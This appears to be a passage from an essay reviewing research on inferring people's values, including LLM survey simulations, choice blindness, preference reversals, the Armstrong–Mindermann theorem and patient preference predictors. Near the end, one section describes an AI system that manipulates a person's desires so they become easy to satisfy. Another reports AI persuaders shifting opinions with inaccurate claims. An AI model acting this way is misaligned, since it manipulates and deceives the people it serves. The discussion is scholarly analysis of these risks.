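In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to retirement among people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using a large European survey of ageing. They described each person to a language model in two ways. One profile left out political opinions and contained only seven facts: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. The other added the person's other survey answers, about 175 in all, on subjects such as health, work, money and family.

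The table compares predictions from the two profiles with those of a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained on other people's answers to the question being predicted. Some results are correlations, and the others are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how accurately a method assigns people to the options they chose.

| Question | Measure | Seven facts | About 175 answers | Random forest |
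|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Most important period when planning savings | F1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Compound interest calculation | F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

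The longer profile was better on every question in the table, but often not by much. If life satisfaction were normally distributed, the correlations would mean putting someone in the correct half of the population 66% of the time instead of 60%. The questions closest to values are how far ahead people plan and how much risk they accept, and the F1 score rose by only 0.07 on each.

The improvement was clearer for whole groups. Across 15 questions, the longer profile reduced the average mismatch between predicted and actual distributions of answers from 0.42 to 0.28, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, and it gave the closer match on 12 of them. With only demographics, the model tended to avoid extreme answers. It also solved the compound interest problem correctly almost every time, unlike the people it was simulating, who were also less calculating than their simulated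 versions in the money games.

Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier American study in which financial knowledge, willingness to take risks and attention to the future jointly affected retirement savings. Only the longer profiles reproduced these combined effects, though some of the effects differed in size or direction from the originals.

This supports the finding that demographics are a poor substitute for asking, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because two of the researchers also worked on the interview study. The comparison doesn't separate causal history from opinions either, because the 175 answers in the longer profile include facts about health, employment and family. The model was also much smaller, because the rules protecting the data prevented the researchers from sending the data to a commercial service.

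More information about a person doesn't help much if it's unrelated to what is being predicted. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, used a model to write profiles of people from their film reviews or shopping histories, then used those profiles to predict how groups such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49 would answer surveys. The profiles rarely did better than naming the group alone. On the General Social Survey, the mismatch between predicted and actual answers was 0.163 with shopping histories and 0.169 with film reviews, compared with 0.151 when the model was given only the group and 0.169 when it was given no information about the group.

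One cause was that the model had to guess each shopper's or reviewer's group, and results improved substantially when it was given the correct one. Profiles based on answers to other questions from the same survey worked better, and improved with more answers. These were predictions about groups, but if the same holds for individuals, a few questions about Ana's father and the job would reveal more about her priority than a long record of what she buys.

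## Why answers and choices also underdetermine values

Even a few well-chosen questions about the job and her father could mislead us about Ana's priority. She may not know her priority, or she may know it and hide it. She may have no settled priority and form one while answering, or the interviewer may change the one she has. Her answer could sound the same in all four cases.

### Explaining one's own choices

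Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers also found a position effect when they asked 378 people about four different nightgowns.

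In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Each word pair was meant to suggest a particular answer, in this case Tide. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the suggested answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

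Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing what did. This gives the right answer when the real cause is obvious. If Ana says she would stay because her father needs her, she may be right about herself, or she may be giving the reason people expect from a daughter.

The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, so the stocking study doesn't show that people are unaware of how they decide. The study is also weak evidence about values, because a shopper who didn't realise that position had influenced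 her could still have known that she cared about quality.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people know their own priorities. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated each attribute's weight from the choices and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

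The average correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when such people were excluded, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and could earn money by judging that person's weights accurately, yet they did worse than the person who had made the choices. This is good evidence that people know something about their priorities that an observer could not infer from their behaviour. But the participants had just made 100 similar choices from a list of attributes, whereas Ana faces her decision for the first time.

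Stated priorities seem less informative when they are abstract. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who gave a quality higher priority preferred models that other participants had perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on simple text-based measures of it. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

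The text measures may have missed what readers meant by words like "factual", so the mismatch doesn't prove that people were wrong about themselves. Still, adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. The advantage of concrete requests is another reason to ask Ana about her cousin moving in rather than how important family is to her.

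### Defending the opposite opinion

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold the moral opinions they state. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed reversed versions of the same statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

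The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones. Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, either immediately or when asked about them afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Researchers call this choice blindness. They first found it by asking people which of two faces was more attractive and then handing them the photograph they hadn't chosen. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of those swaps at the time.

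Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the people in the park had no real opinions, because that would mean that half of all Swedes have no view on the most prominent moral issues in their country. Participants also had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in, and the experimenter summed up each altered answer by asking, for example, "so you do agree that" surveillance should be permitted. Someone who assumes they meant what they marked can find an argument for it without believing it.

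The more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen an end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong did no better than others. So an interviewer would learn more by asking Ana how strongly she feels about this particular question than by asking whether she has strong moral opinions in general.

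Offhand opinions may also be easier to reverse than the commitments behind them. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test, run online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants let 55% of 4,848 reversed answers stand. The researchers then told them that an algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they didn't intend to vote for. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group whose answers were not altered, and this difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier Swedish experiment did find changes in voting intentions, so they are not always this stable.

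Participants in Argentina were less confident in the reversed answers, even those they didn't correct. An interviewer could therefore read Ana's answers back to her and ask how sure she is of each. Low confidence might reveal an answer that doesn't fit her, even if she doesn't ask to change it.

Most adults in the New Zealand study kept much the same value priorities for three years, which also suggests that central values are firmer than single opinions. Ana might defend either side of a statement about whether adult children should live near their parents, and still never waver in her love for her own father. But she may be less sure whether to put him before this job, because she has never faced that choice.

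### When two questions give two rankings

People can also be consistent each time they answer a question and still have no single ranking. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a higher chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

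Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about the two bets below. The expected values follow from the odds.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 | 35 in 36 |
| Prize, in points | 1,600 | 400 |
| Loss otherwise, in points | 150 | 100 |
| Expected value, in points | 385 | 386 |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

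The bets are worth almost the same on average. The student chose B every time and bid more for A every time, so repeating either question would only have made an observer more confident in one of two incompatible rankings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people setting a price for a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the bet's other features, so the size of the prize affects the price most. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the reversals are not limited to students in a laboratory.

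Something similar could happen to Ana. Asked to choose between the job and staying, she might think about her father alone in his flat and choose to stay. Asked how much extra pay would make up for leaving him, she might start from the salary and name a sum smaller than the increase on offer. She could give both answers honestly and without error, because each question might lead her to think about different things. She may not have ranked the two options before she was asked.

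### Concealment

Ana may also know her priority and hide it. Lieberman and colleagues, for example, asked students only about other people's incest because they doubted students would be honest about their own inclinations.

Concealment makes some answers more trustworthy than others. Suppose half of the people in Ana's position put their father first and say so. The other half put their career first, but 30% of them claim to put their father first. An interviewer who believes the answer "my father" will be right 77% of the time, while one who believes "my career" will always be right, because nobody in the example has a reason to fake the embarrassing answer.

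### Answers changed by the questioner

A language model interviewer could influence a great many people's answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

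Elite competitive debaters raised agreement with a proposal by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. The systems' main advantage seems to have been how much information they could provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited a system to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

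These systems had instructions to persuade, whereas an interviewer is supposed to find out what someone already thinks. An interviewer that mostly asks questions would make far fewer claims, so it would probably have a smaller effect. But it can also influence people by attributing to them things they haven't said, as Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot did when it offered a woman a values card listing feelings she had never mentioned.

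Most of the AI systems' persuasive effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. So asking Ana again some months later could correct most of an interviewer's influence, but not if an AI system had already declined the job for her based on her first answer.

Asking again after a delay would also help identify opinions she had made up on the spot, because she might make up a different one the second time. It wouldn't help if she was hiding something and kept to her story, or if the form of the question always pushed her the same way. Asking in a different form can reveal the effect of the question's form, as it did with the bets, but it can't determine which of the two answers an AI system should act on.

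### Inferring values from choices

People's answers can conflict or mislead. Their choices can add information, as the money games showed, where interviews did not make predictions more accurate. But inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how well people choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this assumption can't come from the choices themselves. They represent a person by two things. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

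$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. This is a little like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of the reward.

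Suppose Ana stays if her father would otherwise be alone, but takes the job if her cousin moves in with him. At least three interpretations of her values fit this behaviour exactly.

| Reading | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |

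If we reverse all of someone's values and also assume that they pursue the opposite of what they value, the two changes cancel out and their behaviour stays the same, as the first two rows illustrate.

All three readings make the same predictions about Ana but differ on how to help her. On the first reading, an AI system should help her stay when her father would be alone. On the second, it should get her to leave him in that case, and to turn the job down once the cousin has moved in. On the third, nothing it does matters to her.

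Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help. If the observer knew that she was rational, seeing her in enough different situations could resolve much of the ambiguity about her reward function, but it can't without some assumption about her rationality.

The result is a practical problem because it also applies to plausible explanations of Ana's choice, not only to the far-fetched one that she is perfectly anti-rational. She may stay because her father matters more to her than the job. Or the job may matter more, and she stays because she can't face the guilt of leaving, though she would later wish she had overcome it. Her friends could watch her turn the job down and still disagree for years about which explanation is right.

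### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't work for inferring values. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it.

A program that describes a planner and a reward function also contains everything needed to work out the behaviour, because one can simply apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three readings in the table add almost nothing to it. The first, for example, says only that Ana gets a reward for whatever she does and that she maximises reward. For each of these three readings, and for every pair (p, R) that fits her behaviour,

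$$K(\text{reading}) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where c is the length of the few extra instructions needed to turn one explanation into the other. The three readings are therefore always among the simplest.

A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly guilt affects Ana, in which situations, and which of its effects count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation is therefore considerably more complex than the three readings, but they call this a conjecture and haven't proved it. Their main support is that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, so behaviour alone can't determine what counts as a mistake.

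The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation of Ana, but they would have to know that explanation first.

Simplicity also doesn't reliably separate a realistic explanation from its mirror image, in which both the values and the way of pursuing them are reversed. The two have similar complexity, since a program for one needs only a few extra instructions to produce the other. Even a small difference in length can matter, because the usual formal version of the preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability with each additional bit of program length. A difference of ten bits makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times more probable. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the realistic explanation is the shorter one.

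### Adding assumptions about human error

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for an AI system to infer the rest.

Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose what they value more but sometimes err at random. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^v, where v is the option's value. If Ana chose her father over her work in nine of ten similar situations, the method would infer that she values that choice more by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Assuming noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational reading, but the method would infer the same 2.2 units if guilt caused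 all nine choices, because it cannot represent an error that always goes in the same direction.

Other methods assume a particular bias and estimate its strength along with the person's values. Suppose leaving her father would hurt Ana immediately, while the job's benefits would build up month by month. If the system assumes she looks two years ahead, turning the job down implies that the hurt outweighs 24 months of benefits. If it assumes she looks only six months ahead, the same choice implies only that the hurt outweighs six months of benefits, so by her own standards she might be better off taking the job.

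The system could use her other decisions, such as whether she saves for things she clearly wants, to estimate how far ahead she looks. But this requires another assumption about her values, that she does want those things, even if hardly anyone would dispute it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a decision is made. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might hold the only hand that beats it. She stays in the game. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she will, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. An observer who could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's confidence could tell which motive she had, provided they knew which parts of her decision process represented each.

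Asking is the closest most people can get to seeing how someone else made a decision. If Ana said that she stayed because she felt guilty and wishes she hadn't, her answer would be excellent evidence, provided she was honest and understood herself. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to her answer too. An observer who trusts her assumes that people mostly mean what they say, at least when they are calm and have no reason to lie.

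The close match that Morris and colleagues found between people's reports and their choices also depends on assumptions of this kind. To estimate the weights, the researchers assumed that each person either weighed all the attributes or used some combination of three common shortcuts. That assumption is reasonable, and the match is a good reason to believe that the reports and choices reflect the same priorities. But in principle, someone who chose and reported the exact opposite of what they valued would have produced the same match.

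An AI system that acts on its inferences can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that gives a high probability to R being a person's values and a low probability to the values being whatever the person pursues after the system manipulates them. If the new goals are easy enough to satisfy, manipulating the person can have the higher expected reward despite that low probability. In Ana's case, a system could persuade her to stop wanting the job and then count her contentment as a success. To identify this as a failure, it would need evidence of what she valued that it had not produced, such as her earlier answers or what it knows of the life that shaped her.

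## Combining history with answers, and replacing answers when no one can be asked

Ana's history is still useful after she has answered some questions. It gives someone a starting estimate to correct using her answers, and it can help them decide which answers to distrust. If she could no longer answer, her history might be most of the evidence anyone had about her values. Doctors regularly face that situation with unconscious patients, so medicine provides the best evidence on how well anything can replace a person's own answers.

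### History as a starting estimate

Imagine a scale that measures how strongly people put family before career, where people's true positions have a variance of 1. Someone who knows nothing about Ana can only guess the average, so their uncertainty about her position has a variance of 1. Suppose her history explains 20% of the variation, about the same share that the best model in the Fragile Families Challenge explained for school grades. That leaves a variance of 0.8. Each answer she gives equals her true position plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1.

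If everything follows a normal distribution, the remaining variance V after she answers is given by

$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{1}{V_0} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where V₀ is the variance before she answers and N is the noise variance in the average of her answers. With one answer, V is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 without her history and 1/(1.25 + 1) = 0.44 with it. Averaging four answers with independent errors reduces N to 0.25, and history then makes hardly any difference.

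But all four answers may be wrong in the same way. Suppose half of the noise in each answer comes from Ana's wish to sound like a good daughter. Averaging reduces the other half from 0.5 to 0.125 but leaves this shared bias at 0.5, so N is 0.625.

| What Ana has said | Remaining variance without history | Remaining variance with history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One answer | 0.50 | 0.44 |
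| Four answers, independent errors | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Four answers, half the noise in common | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| The same, with that bias also distorting her history | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Ana's history is worth a quarter of one answer when errors are independent, but much more when her answers share a bias. In that case, without her history, she would need to give about twelve answers instead of four to bring the variance down to 0.35, and no number of answers would bring it below 0.33.

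The last row shows why the source of the history matters. If Ana told her biographer about her mother's illness, she may have given a version that makes her sound like a good daughter. If the same bias distorts this account as much as her answers, adding the history reduces the variance only from 0.385 to 0.383. A letter from the time or a friend's recollection would be less likely to contain the same bias.

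These figures are averages over many people, and a starting estimate based on history can make the final estimate less accurate for someone unusual. Suppose Ana's true position is +1 but her history suggests −0.5. If she gives one answer of +1, the combined estimate is 0.17, compared with 0.50 without the history. With four independent answers averaging +1, the estimate is 0.64 with the history and 0.80 without it, so an atypical person can largely correct the error by giving more answers.

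Sarma and Hay's proposal to start from mammalian values would help even less with Ana's priority, because those values hardly differ between people.

### History as a theory of error

A starting estimate can reduce the influence of a misleading answer, but it can't identify which answers are misleading. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, so any method needs assumptions about error from elsewhere. Research on other people can supply some of these assumptions. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers favoured the stockings on the far right, although all the pairs were identical. Hardly anyone cares where a pair of stockings lies on a table, so this was almost certainly an error, and a researcher could allow for it when shoppers choose between pairs that do differ.

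Ana's own history can help in the same way. If her aunts praised devoted daughters throughout her childhood, she may find it hard to tell an older woman that she wants to leave. An interviewer who knew this could let her answer in writing, or be more skeptical if she answered "my father" than if she answered "my career".

In the numerical example, using history to explain the common bias can be more useful than using it to improve the starting estimate. If history explained a fifth of the common bias and nothing about Ana's value, the variance after four answers would fall from 0.38 to 0.34. If it explained a fifth of her value instead, the variance would fall only to 0.35. Further answers can make up for a poor starting estimate, but they can't remove the common bias.

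Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 method as a promising first try at learning about error. It first assumes that a person is noisily rational, then adjusts its model of how the person chooses to fit systematically irrational behaviour. Their theorem still applies, so some of the method's conclusions must come from its starting assumption. Evolutionary and psychological research could provide a more realistic starting assumption than noisy rationality.

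Such research assumes its conclusion when people disagree about whether something is an error at all. A psychologist might trace Ana's guilt about leaving to the way her mother raised her and conclude that an AI system should ignore it. But the same upbringing probably contributed to her love for her father, and the psychologist wouldn't want the system to ignore that. Since the history explains both feelings, the psychologist is relying on their own judgement that only the love belongs to her values.

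Evolutionary explanations have the same gap, since people may want to keep a desire that no longer helps them reproduce. A theory of error also can't just assume that a suspect origin discredits a value.

Assumptions about error are safest when they come from cases where nobody disputes what people want, as with the stockings. It also helps if the person accepts the assumptions. Ana could hear how her aunts' praise may have affected her and then say whether she wants her guilt to count. This relies on another answer from her, but she would give it with a particular source of error in mind.

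### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

A patient in a coma can't answer questions about their values. Some people write an advance directive, which states what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Most people don't, and a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement.

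Researchers test surrogates by asking people what they would want in imaginary situations and having their surrogates guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier discussions of the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

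A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71% for surrogates, with half of the results between 64% and 75%. It also includes a 1997 study in which surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which the only apparent effect of such discussions was that surrogates less often said they didn't know.

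Even 68% may overstate how much surrogates know about the individual, because when nearly everyone wants the same thing, a surrogate can guess right without that knowledge. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives full results for 200 pairs. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the patients' most common answer.

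| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates correct | Commonest answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or joining a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Unlike a doctor with survey data, the surrogates didn't know what most patients would say. Their kappa scores were close to chance, between −0.02 and 0.18 across the study's four scenarios, so they knew almost nothing about how their own relative differed from other patients.

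This helps to reconcile the 68% with the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. The claim is too strong as a summary of all the studies but nearly right for difficult cases. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates guess only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better.

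Surrogates also seem to make systematic errors. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed that decisions should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. The study suggests that partners' different attitudes to risk may explain some of the inaccuracy. If so, a cautious husband's guesses about his wife would all err in the same direction. Asking him more questions about her wouldn't help much, but asking what he would want for himself might, because a doctor could then adjust for his preferences.

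Knowing the patient's biography doesn't appear to solve the problem. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reaches the conclusion in its title and cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some of the surrogates' apparent ignorance may therefore come from answering a different question from the one researchers intended.

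### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives know so little about what distinguishes the patient, a prediction from other people's answers might be as accurate as theirs. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule came from surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

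The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier than most. Many also described the patient's chances only in words such as "unlikely", and the researchers' decision about how the rule should treat such wording could have favoured the rule slightly. Still, people who knew the patient well did no better than a rule that would make the same prediction about a stranger.

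Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a more detailed proposal in 2014, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys to record people's characteristics, attitudes, relevant experiences and preferences in imaginary medical situations. A statistical model would combine these people's answers with facts about an incapacitated patient to estimate what the patient would want.

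*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning. Its three models used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their partners did.

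The best accuracy was 70.6%. How good that is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, always guessing yes would have been almost as accurate. The comparison with partners is more informative because the models and partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question.

Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A prediction could therefore match what a patient wanted last year but not what they would want now. An advance directive can also be out of date, though the patient at least had the chance to update it.

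### A model of the patient

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, want to personalize the predictor. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially. Most women of her age and background might refuse this, but she might have chosen differently.

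Their proposal is to fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, which could include:

- emails, blog posts and social media activity
- medical records and past treatment decisions
- answers to questions about treatment in imaginary situations
- choices in experiments designed to reveal trade-offs
- relatives' answers about what the patient would want

The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be. The list of inputs mixes behaviour, answers and other people's testimony, so a successful model wouldn't show which of them had made its predictions accurate.

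By April 2026 the team had not finished and formally tested their own prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they cite Park and colleagues' interviews as grounds for optimism and suggest that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so it can't be compared with the surrogates' 68%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports both raw accuracy and accuracy relative to that consistency for simulations of people who had each provided more than 500 answers. The simulations predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 87.7% of the benchmark from people's own consistency.

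Language models may not be the best way to use a person's past choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82% of decisions correctly, or 76% in the version that allowed for indecision. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports that language models with access to people's written explanations did no better than a linear model fitted to those people's answers.

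These results suggest that a few dozen concrete choices that people make while they are well could be more useful than years of their emails, although deciding who should receive an organ differs from deciding about one's own care.

Nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient may die or may recover but have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on the stated preferences of people who can still decide, including some who are close to losing that ability. This test allows a fair comparison with surrogates, but it measures agreement with people's answers, which have errors of their own.

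Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to the whole approach. If the patient's writings contain relevant statements, she argues, doctors and relatives should read them directly, because training a model on them loses the date, the audience and whether the patient was joking. If there are none, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while sounding like the patient. She would instead have an AI system find relevant passages and quote them with their date and context, leaving the decision to relatives and doctors.

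Marchegiani's concern about context is convincing, especially when a family might mistake a familiar tone for evidence. But many weak clues can together be relevant evidence. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews improved predictions even of answers that participants had neither stated nor implied in them. Marchegiani could correctly reply that such predictions depend on correlations among other people, but that doesn't make them inaccurate. Her alternative also leaves relatives to weigh the evidence, and their errors were the reason for building predictors. An old email might correct a husband's memory of what his wife said, but he could still interpret it according to what he would want for himself.

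### Autonomy and inference from groups

Doctors might wrong a patient by relying on even an accurate prediction. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* lists "naked statistical evidence", a legal term, among the main concerns. If one company owns 99% of a town's blue buses and a blue bus hits someone, many legal scholars think this figure alone isn't enough to hold the company liable. By the same reasoning, doctors shouldn't withhold treatment from someone merely because most similar people would refuse it.

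Defenders of predictors reply that a court presumes the defendant isn't liable, whereas many of these medical cases have no preferred treatment to start from. A doctor who ignores the statistics still has to decide, perhaps by relying on a relative's guess. The reply is strongest for patients with no relatives and no record of their wishes. It is weaker when someone who knows the patient has a specific reason to think the patient was unusual, because a high percentage from the predictor could lead doctors to disregard that reason.

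Earp and colleagues discuss a more demanding objection, that respecting patients means relying only on reasons and evidence they would have considered themselves. Nobody refuses a ventilator because of their age group and marital status. In their later paper, they answer that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment is useful even if nobody understands why. This is a good answer if he mainly cared about which treatment he received.

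He might also have cared about how others worked out his wishes. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, makes this a separate objection to predictors. The personalised model is supposed to predict such preferences too, but it would have to learn from a person's emails to discover that they would have hated this, which makes it an awkward solution. Asking people in advance would be better. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting them choose on an advance directive between a surrogate and a statistical prediction, but recognised that people without a directive would still need a default.

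In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using these predictors, but many of those interviewed thought surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. They also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors might be biased against minorities.

Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in preferences. A model trained on such records could be biased, treating mistrust of doctors as a wish for more treatment. This history is a reason to distrust the records, but we can't tell from it whether a particular patient wanted resuscitation or was afraid that doctors would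 give up too soon. The paper predicts that models built on the patient's own data will do much better, but warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

A predictor's designers must also decide whether it should predict what patients would choose or what would best fit their values. Earp and colleagues prefer the latter, and give the example of someone who had always refused injections because of an extreme fear of needles. Few people would want to die because of such a fear. But a model trained on this patient's decisions would learn only that they refused injections, and someone who refused out of conviction could have the same record. To treat the two patients differently, doctors would need to know why each had refused.

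## Whether origins are part of a value or a reason to revise it

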